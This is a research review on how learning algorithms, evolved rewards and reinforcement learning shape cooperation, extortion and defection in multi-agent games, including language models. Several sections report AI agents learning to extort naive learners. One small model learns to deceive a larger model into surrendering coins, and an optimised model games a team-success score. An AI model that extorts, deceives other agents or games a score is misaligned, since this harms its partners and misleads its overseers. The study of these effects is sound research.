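Bouteiller and colleagues simulated 200,000 LOLA learners that met a new random partner at every step. In their stag hunt, an agent that hunts hare always earns 1, and an agent that hunts stag earns s if its partner also hunts stag, and nothing otherwise. A population of naive learners ended up hunting only hare, while a population of LOLA learners ended up hunting only stag.

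When s = 1.8 and everyone hunts stag half the time, a naive learner's gradient towards stag is 1.8/2 − 1 = −0.1. Looking ahead adds 0.18 at the learning rates the researchers used, which makes the gradient positive. In mixed populations at s = 1.8, more than 86% of the agents had to be LOLA learners before they could lead the naive ones to hunt stag. This threshold falls to zero at s = 2, where a naive learner's initial gradient no longer favours hare.

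LOLA did less well in the Hawk-Dove game, where two doves share a resource, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks injure each other. One agent's aggression makes aggression less attractive to the other, so LOLA encourages agents to be aggressive. A single LOLA policy playing against itself chose Hawk 70% of the time and earned less than a naive one. In a large population, LOLA learners reached the same average behaviour as naive learners, but more slowly.

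LOLA may not benefit the individual learner in these populations. A LOLA learner relies on its partner's next learning step, but then moves on to another partner and almost never meets the agent it influenced again. At the start of the stag hunt, each LOLA learner gives up some payoff to hunt stag more often, and other agents get nearly all the benefit of what its partner learned. The population still reaches the better outcome because no agent in the simulation can switch to another learning rule.

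### Learning from many episodes

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, developed a method that needs no access to the co-player's weights, payoffs or learning rule. The naive co-player updates its policy after each batch of parallel games. The learning-aware agent updates only after a series of these batches, remembers what happened in earlier ones, and aims to maximize its total payoff over the series. The co-player's learning thus becomes part of the agent's environment, and the agent can learn by trial and error how to influence it.

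The main difficulty is giving each action the right amount of credit. If the co-player learns from B parallel games, the method multiplies the derivative of each action's log-probability by

(payoff still to come in the same game + payoff in all later episodes of all B games) / B,

and adds up the results. Suppose B = 100. One act of retaliation then changes only about a hundredth of the data from which the co-player learns, but the changed co-player goes on to play all 100 games. A method that credits the act only with later payoffs in its own game misses what happens in the other 99.

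Meulemans and colleagues proved that their estimate of the gradient is unbiased. An earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current episode. When they used M-FOS to train the same neural network in the same mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, the whole group ended up defecting.

### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues also asked why learning awareness should lead to cooperation, since an agent that can steer a naive learner has an incentive to exploit it. They found that such an agent does exploit naive learners, by extortion, a type of strategy Press and Dyson described in 2012. An extorter cooperates just often enough that its partner does best by always cooperating.

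In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, which Meulemans and colleagues also used, an extorter with p = 0.7 and q = 0 cooperates with probability 0.7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that cooperates in a share x of the rounds earns an average of 2 × 0.7x − x = 0.4x per round, so it learns to cooperate every time. The partner then earns 0.4 per round and the extorter 1.3, whereas each would earn 1 if both always cooperated. Learning-aware agents found such strategies even when they started as unconditional defectors.

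Two extorters do badly together at first, because neither cooperates unless the other does. But each one's degree of reciprocity is 0.7, which is above c/b = 1/2, so the other gains by cooperating more. If both follow the independent gradient, their forgiveness q starts to rise, and p rises faster as cooperation becomes more common. Along this path (1 − p)² + q² stays constant, so the pair ends up at p = 1 and q = 0.3 and cooperates in every round. Harsher extorters can stop short of full cooperation. If they start from p = 0.6, q rises until reciprocity has dropped to 1/2, and the pair stops at about 24% cooperation.

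Meulemans and colleagues observed this change from extortion to cooperation with policies that also took the agent's own last move into account. They then trained agents in mixed groups from the start. Playing against naive learners drew the agents away from defection and towards extortion, and playing against each other turned extortion into cooperation. In groups without naive learners, the agents remained in mutual defection. None of their co-players updated its policy during a series, so the agents could not learn that reciprocity can change a co-player's behaviour.

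This also explains why LOLA leads to cooperation even without naive learners in the group. A LOLA learner simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's real policy. If it looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated partner stays close to the real one, so the gradient combines the incentive to extort with the effect of facing another extorter. With 20 steps, the simulated partner moves too far from the real one, and only the incentive to extort remains. In the researchers' tests, agents that looked 20 steps ahead earned little from each other, but a new naive learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate on unfair terms.

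The method also worked in a more complex game, in which two agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for a while. Learning-aware agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped less than agents trained with earlier methods. Those that trained only against naive agents got them to do more of the cleaning, but the naive agents still earned more than they did with co-players trained by the earlier methods, because there were fewer zaps and more apples.

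### Co-players that adapt within a single game

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that this machinery is unnecessary. A sequence model, a neural network that reads the whole history of a game before each move, can adapt to its partner through in-context learning, that is, without changing its weights. The model can therefore serve as the naive learner within a game, while the slow training of its weights serves as the learning-aware agent.

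The agents played games of 100 rounds, again with b = 2 and c = 1. They played half of their games with another learning agent and half with a fixed partner. Each fixed partner cooperated according to five probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning in which each agent maximises its own payoff. In the other, the network learns to predict actions, observations and rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the action that does better. It later trains on the games played this way. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

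It would be easy to assume that the random partners taught them to cooperate, but most of these partners probably rewarded defection, since random policies are seldom reciprocal enough to be worth cooperating with. Weis and colleagues instead trace the cooperation to a sequence of three steps, which they reproduced separately:

1. An agent that trained only against random fixed partners learned to work out during a game what its partner was doing, and to switch to the best reply.
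2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, using the frozen agent's tendency to adapt.
3. Two extorters then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and their weights gradually absorbed the change.

The second step was weaker with the predictive method. The extorter earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than its victim earned but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned under full cooperation. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25. The third step was less reliable with A2C, because some of the five runs moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into defection.

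Two further experiments each removed part of the set-up. In one, the agents knew from the start of each game whether their partner was a learning agent or a fixed one and, if fixed, its exact probabilities. In the other, they never met fixed partners. The agents ended in mutual defection in both experiments.

The first result is more informative because those agents had exactly the same partners as before. An agent that knows its partner's type can play one way with fixed partners and another with learners, so what it learns from the first group needn't affect how it treats the second. An agent without this information has to adapt to both in the same way, which other learners can exploit. In the second experiment, the researchers also replaced the predictive agents' pretraining data with random moves, so the missing partners may not be the only cause of those agents' defection. But the A2C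 agents, which had no such pretraining, also defected.

### How close the parallel with selection is

LOLA's gradient and selection on altruism weights match most closely, since both include the partner's response. Differences in how fast the parties change also matter, both in learning-aware training and in populations of ordinary gradient learners. The slower party shapes what the faster one learns, whether it is a slow learner that stays reciprocal while others defect or a set of weights that changes only after many games. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained resemble animals in which one hormone controls several responses, since they can't adjust their behaviour towards one kind of partner without affecting how they treat other kinds.

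These experiments do not include inheritance, however. Under selection, agents that earn little leave few copies, so victims of extortion become rarer, but in these experiments they remain. Weis and colleagues kept fixed partners in half of all games, however badly those partners did, and Meulemans and colleagues likewise kept naive learners in the group. The experimenters thus chose to maintain the variety that cooperation seems to need. If poor performers could disappear, the learners might lose their reason to stay adaptable, and whether cooperation would survive is an open question.

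These methods also lack assortment. When one agent's weights change, its partner's weights don't change with them, so relatedness (r) is zero. All the cooperation therefore has to come from the partner's response (ρ), and it can only arise where agents meet the same partner for long enough to see that response. Evolution can also produce cooperation through assortment among agents that never respond to anything, which these methods cannot do.

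### Replications and the choice of training partners

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce several earlier methods before comparing them with their own. Two LOLA learners earned −1.04 per round, close to the −1.06 in the original paper. The method of Meulemans and colleagues has no public code, so the team rebuilt it. The rebuilt version learned to exploit naive learners even faster than the original, but it didn't reproduce the published result in the mixed group, where it scored 0.035 on a measure with a pass mark of 0.5. A fault in the reconstruction could explain this failure, but the mixed-group experiment is the one that supports the route from extortion to cooperation between neural networks. Of two newer methods, LOQA matched its published results in one of six runs and Advantage Alignment in none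 of six.

In the same tournament, two related methods, M-FOS and SHAPER, played each other after training only against naive learners. In a game of Chicken where both players get 3 if they swerve and 0 if they crash, they scored 0.06 and 0.26. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma they scored 1.42 and 1.35, closer to the 1 for mutual defection than the 3 for mutual cooperation. This fits the account by Meulemans and colleagues, in which extorters become cooperative only by training against each other.

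Language models can also learn to exploit other learners. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one small model, the shaper, to influence another that learned naively. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, whereas two naive models earned 1 each by defecting. An extorter of the kind Press and Dyson described leaves its partner at least as well off as under mutual defection, so this shaper must have relied on its partner being slow to learn. In a stag hunt, where the shaper had nothing to gain from exploitation, both models earned 3.96, compared with 1.30 for two naive ones.

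Most of these tests involve only two agents. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found that LOLA did considerably worse in a donation game among ten agents than a method in which agents judge each other by experience and gossip.

Lee and colleagues also trained a small network as a learning rule that updates an agent's policy after each match, using only that agent's own experience. By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner facing this rule cooperated in 93% of rounds, while the agent using the rule cooperated in 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy in every match, the naive learner cooperated in 14% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on how the agent's policy changed over time. Two agents that both used the rule cooperated with each other in over 99% of the final rounds.

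The way the network was trained suggests a simpler explanation for the second result than extortion turning into cooperation. The network trained against copies of itself 40% of the time, and in those games Lee and colleagues credited each agent with the average of the two agents' payoffs. For two copies of one policy, this is equivalent to following the shared-policy gradient, which favours cooperation even if neither copy can influence what the other learns.

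## Selecting the rewards under which agents learn

Learning-aware agents influence each other's policies but inherit nothing from more successful agents. A two-loop design adds inheritance. In the inner loop, each agent has a fixed reward function and adjusts its policy by gradient to increase that reward. In the outer loop, a program scores the agents by their material payoffs, copies the reward functions of high scorers with small random changes, and discards those of low scorers. An agent may learn to help its partner because its reward includes the partner's payoff, but the program keeps that reward function only if the agent's own material payoff is high compared with other agents'.

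*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes a 1991 system by Ackley and Littman in which agents inherited one fixed neural network that produced rewards and a second one that learned from them. An outer loop can also select rewards that serve a goal the designer chooses. Muszyński and colleagues looked for rewards that would make a Pong player win, lose or keep the ball in play. The best reward for reaching a goal can differ from the goal itself. When the goal was to keep the ball in play, the selected reward also gave the player credit for scoring points, even though scoring ends the rally.

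Of the training methods covered so far, selecting rewards is the closest to Alger and Weibull's model of inherited altruism weights (α). The reward function replaces the inherited weight, and learning replaces working out an equilibrium. Evolution strategies usually select the policy itself rather than the reward function.

Alger and Weibull had to assume either that agents know each other's weights or that they don't. In a two-loop system, whether the weights are effectively known depends on how long partners train together. If two learners stay together until their actions settle, each learns a best reply to the other's actual behavior, as if it had known the other's weight. If every learner keeps changing partners, its policy adapts to the population as a whole, so a rare reward function has no effect on how its partners act, and the weights are hidden in practice. Dridi and Akçay (2018)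 argue similarly in *Learning to Cooperate* that animals can reveal their preferences to each other through repeated interactions.

### Evolved rewards in two resource games

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, ran an early experiment of this kind with neural networks. Five agents at a time played one of two grid games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where other apples are still hanging, so agents destroy the supply if they quickly pick every apple. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fine another agent 50 points.

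Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus an extra reward from a small network with two hidden units. The input to this network was a running total of every player's recent rewards, in which a reward counted half as much after about 27 steps. The outer loop changed the network's weights. The population had 50 agents, and the program drew new groups of five for each game.

Without the additional reward, agents ended up with a total of about 0 points per game in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they get if everyone picks as fast as possible. Wang and colleagues then compared three ways of evolving the reward networks:

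- **Own networks, random groups.** Agents did no better than before in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest.
- **Own networks, sorted groups.** The program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those with similar ranks. Agents did very well in both games.
- **Shared networks, random groups.** All five players in a game had different policies but the same reward network, and the outer loop scored that network by the group's total. Agents did about as well as in sorted groups, and about as well as earlier agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

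The first result fits the theory of hidden weights. Partners kept changing, so no policy could adapt to any one agent's reward network, and relatedness (r) was about zero. Under the theory, selection should then favour selfish rewards. The result isn't a clean test, though, because the agents had some memory and could respond to each other within a game.

Sorting made cooperative reward networks more likely to meet each other, which raised r. But cooperation didn't improve when Wang and colleagues sorted agents that had no reward networks. This is probably because these agents still learned only from their own apples, and their gradients were computed with the other agents' policies held fixed. The outer loop also copied successful policies, but further learning could undo any cooperation in them. Assortment seems to help only if selection can change what the agents learn from.

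When all five agents in a group share a reward network, relatedness (r) is 1 for the reward, even though their policies differ. A network that makes its carriers selfish therefore harms all five, and scoring it by the group's total is equivalent to scoring it by its carriers' average earnings. Agents rarely have an honest signal of who is cooperative, and this method doesn't need one, but the designer has to make sure that everyone in a group has the same reward network.

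Selection produced different rewards in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to be rewarded when others were. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a way to discourage others from overpicking.

### Which rewards evolve in learning animals

Dridi and Akçay studied the same two processes in a mathematical model where pairs of animals play the donation game repeatedly and learn by trial and error. Each animal inherits four numbers, which determine how rewarding or unpleasant it finds each of the game's four outcomes. It learns from these inner rewards, but its number of offspring depends on the real payoffs once learning has settled.

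In this model, a pair can settle on an outcome only if both animals find it rewarding. Dridi and Akçay first compared four types:

| Type | Finds these outcomes rewarding |
|---|---|
| Realistic | Those in which it gains materially |
| Other-regarding | Those in which it cooperates |
| Selfish | Those in which it defects |
| Manipulator | Those in which its partner cooperates |

Realistic animals can invade a selfish population. They learn to defect against selfish partners, so they lose nothing, and they sometimes settle on cooperation with each other. Whether they cooperate depends on luck in the first few rounds, because they find both mutual cooperation and exploiting a partner rewarding.

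Each of the other three types can invade a population of other-regarding animals. Other-regarding animals can spread among realistic ones, but only if realistic animals learn to cooperate more often with them than with each other. With b = 3 and c = 1, an other-regarding animal earns 3q − 1 from a realistic partner that learns to cooperate with probability q. Two realistic animals that settle on cooperation half the time earn 1 each on average, so q has to be above 2/3. Other-regarding animals have an advantage only because their partners learn to respond to them, which is also what lets altruism spread among strangers in Alger and Weibull's model.

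When Dridi and Akçay let all four numbers evolve freely, no single type took over. At low ratios of benefit to cost, the most common animals resembled the realistic type but also found mutual defection rewarding. At higher ratios, animals more often had conditional rewards, which means they enjoyed mutual cooperation and disliked being exploited. Selfish animals remained common at every ratio, making up the population 15% to 20% of the time.

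In another set of simulations, the inner reward depended on both partners' payoffs. One kind of concern for the partner, based on the product of the two payoffs, stayed near zero when b/c was low and rose suddenly at higher ratios. The capuchin monkeys in Akçay's food-sharing example have a similar concern.

The learning rule limits how far these results apply to trained programs. Dridi and Akçay's animals repeat any action that feels good, even if the alternative would feel better, so whether a pair can settle on an outcome depends on the signs of the four rewards. A policy gradient compares each action with the average, so adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change its average direction, but it could change which outcome the animals settle on.

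### How long partners have to learn

An agent can benefit from its partner's response only if the partner has time to learn it. In Dridi and Akçay's simulations, games of 50 and 150 rounds gave essentially the same results. In games of 10 rounds, however, selfish animals were the most common type at every ratio of benefit to cost. Animals with conditional rewards took longer to learn to defect against selfish partners and lost payoff in the meantime.

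In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect when the outer loop selected whole learning rules. Each learner tries small random changes to its strategy and keeps those that improve its objective. A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff. A fair learner mostly tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the two earn similar amounts, and to reduce the difference when one earns much more.

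With b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of 100,000 runs. When one learner was fair, most pairs ended up cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, the fair learner first cooperates a little because this raises the total payoff. It then begins to cooperate conditionally, so its selfish partner gains by cooperating and learns to do so.

Cooperating first lowers a learner's payoff initially, so the outcome depends on when the outer loop measures success. If it scores learners after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning wins. With somewhat more steps, whichever rule is already common stays common. After about 60 steps, even a small share of fair learners can take over the population. Fair learners need both parts of their objective, total payoff and equality. Learners that maximized only the total ended up cooperating with defectors,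 and those that maximized only equality often ended up with equally low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against a computer program. They would have earned the most by always cooperating, whether the program was generous or extortionate. Their cooperation rose from 31% to 85% against the generous program but stayed at about 33% against the extortionate one. This difference is hard to explain if people learn only from their own earnings.

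However, the outer loop in this study chose between only two hand-designed rules. The study shows that selfish learning can lose, but not that fair learning would survive against every other rule. For example, the candidates didn't include learners that extort their partners.

### Setting relatedness by hand

Running two loops takes a lot of computation because each reward function needs its own round of learning before anyone can score it. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore removed the outer loop and wrote the reward themselves. At every step, an agent receives a reward for each living agent, including itself, in proportion to the fraction of their genes they share. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the relatives expected to live on.

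In one test, five families competed for food on a grid. The agents first learned to attack everyone, then to spare their relatives. Eventually, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill them and take their food. These families also drove out families that Abrantes and colleagues had trained with an evolution strategy, although that method wasn't designed for opponents that keep learning.

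In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) used a similar reward in the donation game. They gave each agent a string of genes and defined the similarity h of two agents as the share of positions at which their genes match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's. In the main experiment, 64 Q-learners each had a different string of six genes and could tell their opponents apart but could not see their genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which h was above c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts if h replaces r.

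This result follows from the reward, because h acts as an altruism weight. The experiment confirms that the agents can learn whom to help, but it doesn't test whether selection would favour a reward with this weight.

Similarity also differs from relatedness. Each gene in the experiment has two equally common variants, so two agents chosen at random match on three of their six genes on average. Their similarity is 1/2, but their relatedness is zero because they match no more often than expected by chance. With b = 3 and c = 1, the reward leads an agent to help such a partner, although natural selection wouldn't favour this help.

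Rosseau and colleagues also placed agents in eight communities, each with its own genes. These agents couldn't recognise opponents, so each used the same strategy against everyone. They cooperated more when fewer links connected different communities and when b/c was higher. Some cooperation appeared even when agents learned only from their own payoffs. Reciprocity can't explain this, since the agents neither remembered past moves nor valued future rewards. They may have explored too little to learn that defecting had a higher payoff, as in the simulations by Geng and colleagues.

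### Hamilton's rule for robots

Engineers have also used Hamilton's rule to decide when one robot should give way to another. In Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, each robot has a destination and a number w that says how important its task is. The cost of a movement is the progress that the robot itself loses, and the benefit is the progress that its neighbour gains. Robot 1 treats its relatedness to robot 2 as w₂/w₁, and it may make only movements that satisfy

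(w₂/w₁) × benefit to robot 2 ≥ cost to robot 1.

Multiplying both sides by w₁ shows that this is a weighted comparison of the two tasks. A movement is allowed if progress on the more important task outweighs the loss on the less important one. Butler and Egerstedt proved that if all robots follow the rule and influence each other, the group as a whole keeps approaching its goals, with each robot's progress weighted by its importance.

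In one simulation, the rule let two robots swap places when they would normally have blocked each other. In another, one of eight robots had an importance of 1,000,000, another had 1,000, and the rest had 1. The others moved out of the most important robot's way, and some temporarily moved away from their own destinations.

This "relatedness" can exceed 1, and it differs between the two partners. If robot 2's task is ten times as important as robot 1's, robot 1 values robot 2's progress ten times as much as its own, while robot 2 values robot 1's progress a tenth as much as its own. Neither number measures which robots tend to meet each other.

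Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to safety in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*. Here, a robot's importance is roughly a constant divided by its distance from its safety limit, so it rises as the robot nears that limit. In their simulation, two robots tried to keep a set distance from each other while staying within fixed limits. When the second robot's constant was 1,000 times the first's, the first robot's choices left the second a wider range of safe movements, and both stayed safe.

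These robots follow the rule because their controllers enforce it. If they could learn, the safety version might give them a reason to stay close to their limits, because neighbours make more room for a robot in danger. The siblings in Alger and Weibull's model had a similar incentive to work less when they expected help. Butler and colleagues avoid the problem by using fixed rules, but a designer who applied the same weights to learning agents would have to check for it.

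### Fixed and selected weights in the same game

The joint project shows how much it matters whether a designer fixes the weight or an outer loop selects it. Suppose two gradient learners play the project, and each learns from its own payoff plus α times its partner's. If the designer sets α to 0.5, they end up with the contributions that Hamilton's rule predicts for siblings. If an outer loop selects α, the theory of stable altruism weights implies other contributions, both for substitutes (k = −0.5) and for complements (k = 0.5):

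| How the weight arises | Weight (k = −0.5) | Contribution | Weight (k = 0.5) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer sets it to 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 1.200 |
| Outer loop, random partners who train together until they settle | −0.200 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| Outer loop, random partners who change at every step | 0 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Outer loop, settled partners who share the same variant half the time | 0.228 | 0.470 | 0.772 | 1.591 |
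| Outer loop, one reward function for both partners | 1.000 | 0.667 | 1.000 | 2.000 |

The figures for the outer loop are inferred from the theory, not measured in experiments. They assume that each learner's actions settle and that the outer loop scores only the payoffs earned after that.

When partners meet at random, a weight of α = 0.5 gives everyone a higher payoff than the selected weights, but it can't survive selection. If contributions are substitutes, two learners with α = 0.5 earn 0.645 each. A learner with α = −0.2 earns 0.758 against an α = 0.5 partner, because it contributes less and the partner learns to make up part of the difference. If contributions are complements, two learners with α = 0.5 earn 1.68 each, while a learner with α = 0.333 earns 1.69 against an α = 0.5 partner. A designer can keep the weight at 0.5 only if nothing in the training process copies agents according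 to their own payoffs.

An experiment could test this with a population of learners that differ only in their weight α. Each pair would train until its contributions settled, and the outer loop would then copy the weights of the learners whose own payoffs were highest. Scoring the learners earlier would confuse the result, because a larger weight might do well only because it makes an agent raise its contribution faster. After many rounds of selection, the average weight should be close to −0.2 when k is −0.5, 0 when k is 0, and 0.333 when k is 0.5.

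The control condition would keep everything the same but give each learner a new random partner after every small step. If partners' learning has the same effect as visible weights, the average should be close to zero for all three values of k. The population would have to be large and the scores precise, because the advantages are small. Among selfish learners, a learner with α = 0.333 earns only 2.6% more than the others when k is 0.5, and one with α = −0.2 earns 1.9% more when k is −0.5.

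## What training does to language models in social dilemmas

Language models are well suited to testing these ideas because copies of one model can play each other and training acts on whole responses. A high reward makes the entire response more likely, including the reasoning that led to the choice, so training on one game can change how a model reasons in others. But a language model's earlier training data already includes text about prisoner's dilemmas, so to measure the effect of training it to play one, we need to know how it would have played without that training.

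### How models play before training on a game

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time when it moved first, 98% after its partner cooperated and 2% after its partner defected. People cooperated 30%, 31% and 6% of the time in the same situations. People cooperated more when cooperation paid more, but GPT-4o's rate hardly changed. Two small OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated. So training on human text doesn't by itself make a model cooperative or selfish.

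Later stages of training also affect how much models cooperate. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of small open models at three stages: after pretraining on text, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played a three-player donation game for 200 rounds and could see the last 40. The pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time, the fine-tuned models 14%, and the models from the final stage 10%.

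The pretrained models may have been choosing almost at random, rather than showing a cooperative disposition that fine-tuning then destroyed. They cooperated equally often whether a gift produced 2.4 times as much benefit as the giver gave up or only 1.1 times. Across six games, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in the final ones. Most of the increase in this effect came from training the models to imitate example answers, before any training on rewards.

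More recent models also differ widely. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests models in a setting where an agent can give up some of its own reward to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. A selfish agent would do so only if its share of the team's benefit exceeded the cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the cost and always helped when it was just above. Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly.

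### Kimi K2.6 against its twin

In August 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each prompt said that the other player was the same model with the same weights, reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders decided whether to hold their prices or cut them. In another, the model had to write a haiku, and the payoffs depended on whether each player's haiku mentioned a river. Some prompts used the payoffs of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. In others, defecting on a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2.

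For each prompt, the program sampled 16 responses from the current model and scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, rather than against a separate twin. It then reinforced the responses that scored above the group's average and weakened those below it. Training continued for 70 steps, until the model's behaviour had settled.

In sample responses to the stallholder prompt at steps 1 and 35, Kimi reasoned that its twin would reach the same conclusion, and held its price. At step 70, it still identified the other player as a copy, but argued that slashing its price was better whatever the copy did.

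The training also changed Kimi's stated views. Over 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory of rational choice. Causal decision theory takes a copy's choice as given and so recommends defecting. On a 130-question decision theory benchmark, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

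The researchers kept words such as "prisoner", "defect" and "decision theory" out of the prompts, but Kimi recognised the game anyway. The trained model still answered almost 90% of the benchmark's factual and reasoning questions correctly, so it hadn't simply become worse at decision theory.

These checks don't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Several prompts included a statement that Kimi's choice had no causal effect on its twin's, which could itself encourage causal reasoning. A more informative control would be to train the same model on the same prompts but also credit each response for what the other responses gained from it.

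### Did the scoring rule make defection inevitable?

For the prompts with donation-game payoffs, the scoring rule always favours defection. Suppose that, in a group of 16 responses, one cooperates and another defects. Both receive the same help from the other 14. The cooperator lowers its own score by 1 and raises the defector's average score by 2/15. The defector therefore scores 17/15 (about 1.13) higher than the cooperator, however many others cooperate, so the program reinforces defection whenever a group contains both actions.

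Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the widely used method of comparing each response with its group's average. When responses affect each other's rewards, GRPO weights a response's total effect on the others by −1/(K − 1), where K is the group size. Kimi's gradient towards cooperation was therefore −b/15 − c, or −1.13. The independent gradient would have been −1, and the shared-policy gradient +1.

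This is Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of −1/15. Responses compete for credit, so each benefits from lowering the others' scores, and the method favours spite. The effect is small in a group of 16, but in a group of two the relatedness is −1 and the gradient is −3.

Gao and colleagues also trained a model with 9 billion weights and predicted its final policies to within 0.02. Those experiments rewarded varied answers, so they support the mathematics but don't test it in social dilemmas. The researchers' corrected method, Team-GRPO, gives the effect on others a weight of +1. It should lead Kimi to cooperate under donation-game payoffs.

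Selection on whole policies would not lead to full cooperation on the prompts where exploiting a cooperator earns 10. Two copies that each cooperate with probability p earn 9p − 8p² each on average. This is highest at p = 9/16, where each earns about 2.5, compared with 1 if both always cooperate. Randomising is the best common policy because the copies make their random choices separately, so one can defect while the other cooperates.

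The scoring rule explains why Kimi learned to defect, but not why its answers about decision theory in general changed. Pretraining had probably already linked defection with causal arguments, and the rewards then strengthened responses that used those arguments. The researchers caution that ordinary training is unlikely to contain such direct copies of the twin's dilemma and could have a weaker effect.

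### Own reward and shared reward

Language models also learn to defect when training assigns credit by comparing each response with responses from other games. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families against themselves, using each player's own reward. They compared each player's result with results from other games, so training followed the ordinary independent gradient. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games tested. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they earned more than greedy players at first but lost this advantage during training.

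In Trust-and-Split, one of the games, two agents divide some coins. Each agent sees only its own rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the better hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. Their combined payoff is highest if they are honest and leave the coins to the agent that values them more.

With Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of training. The table gives an agent's average reward per round:

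| Agent's training | Partner with the same training | Partner trained on its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Shared reward led to almost perfect cooperation between agents trained in the same way, but greedy partners could exploit these agents, as one would expect of copies that have only met cooperators.

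Advantage Alignment is a learning-aware method that needs little enough compute to be used on language models. It encourages an agent to help its partner when the agent has been doing well, and to hurt its partner when the agent has been doing badly. The trained agents mostly returned cooperation and resisted exploitation, and a new learner trained against one of them learned to cooperate. However, two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model family failed.

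A model's cooperative behavior before training doesn't protect it from such learners. In another experiment, Piche and colleagues trained a small agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with fixed weights. The small agent learned to tell the larger model that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and gave up coins.

Cooperation can survive training without being an equilibrium. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) used GRPO to train models that traded against themselves. In some runs, every game in a group eventually earned the same return. GRPO then had no differences to reinforce, so learning stopped, whether or not another strategy would have earned more. A model that cooperates 99.9% of the time would produce a defector in only 1.6% of groups of 16, so its cooperation could last a long time because it almost never tries anything else.

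Shared reward can also improve a team's results without making its members more helpful. Malenfant optimised the prompt for the model Muse Spark 1.1 to raise a score that included the team's success. Success rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to uncover a danger for someone else fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so no agent needed to pay to find out. When Malenfant changed which option was dangerous, success fell to 12.5% in one test and zero in another.

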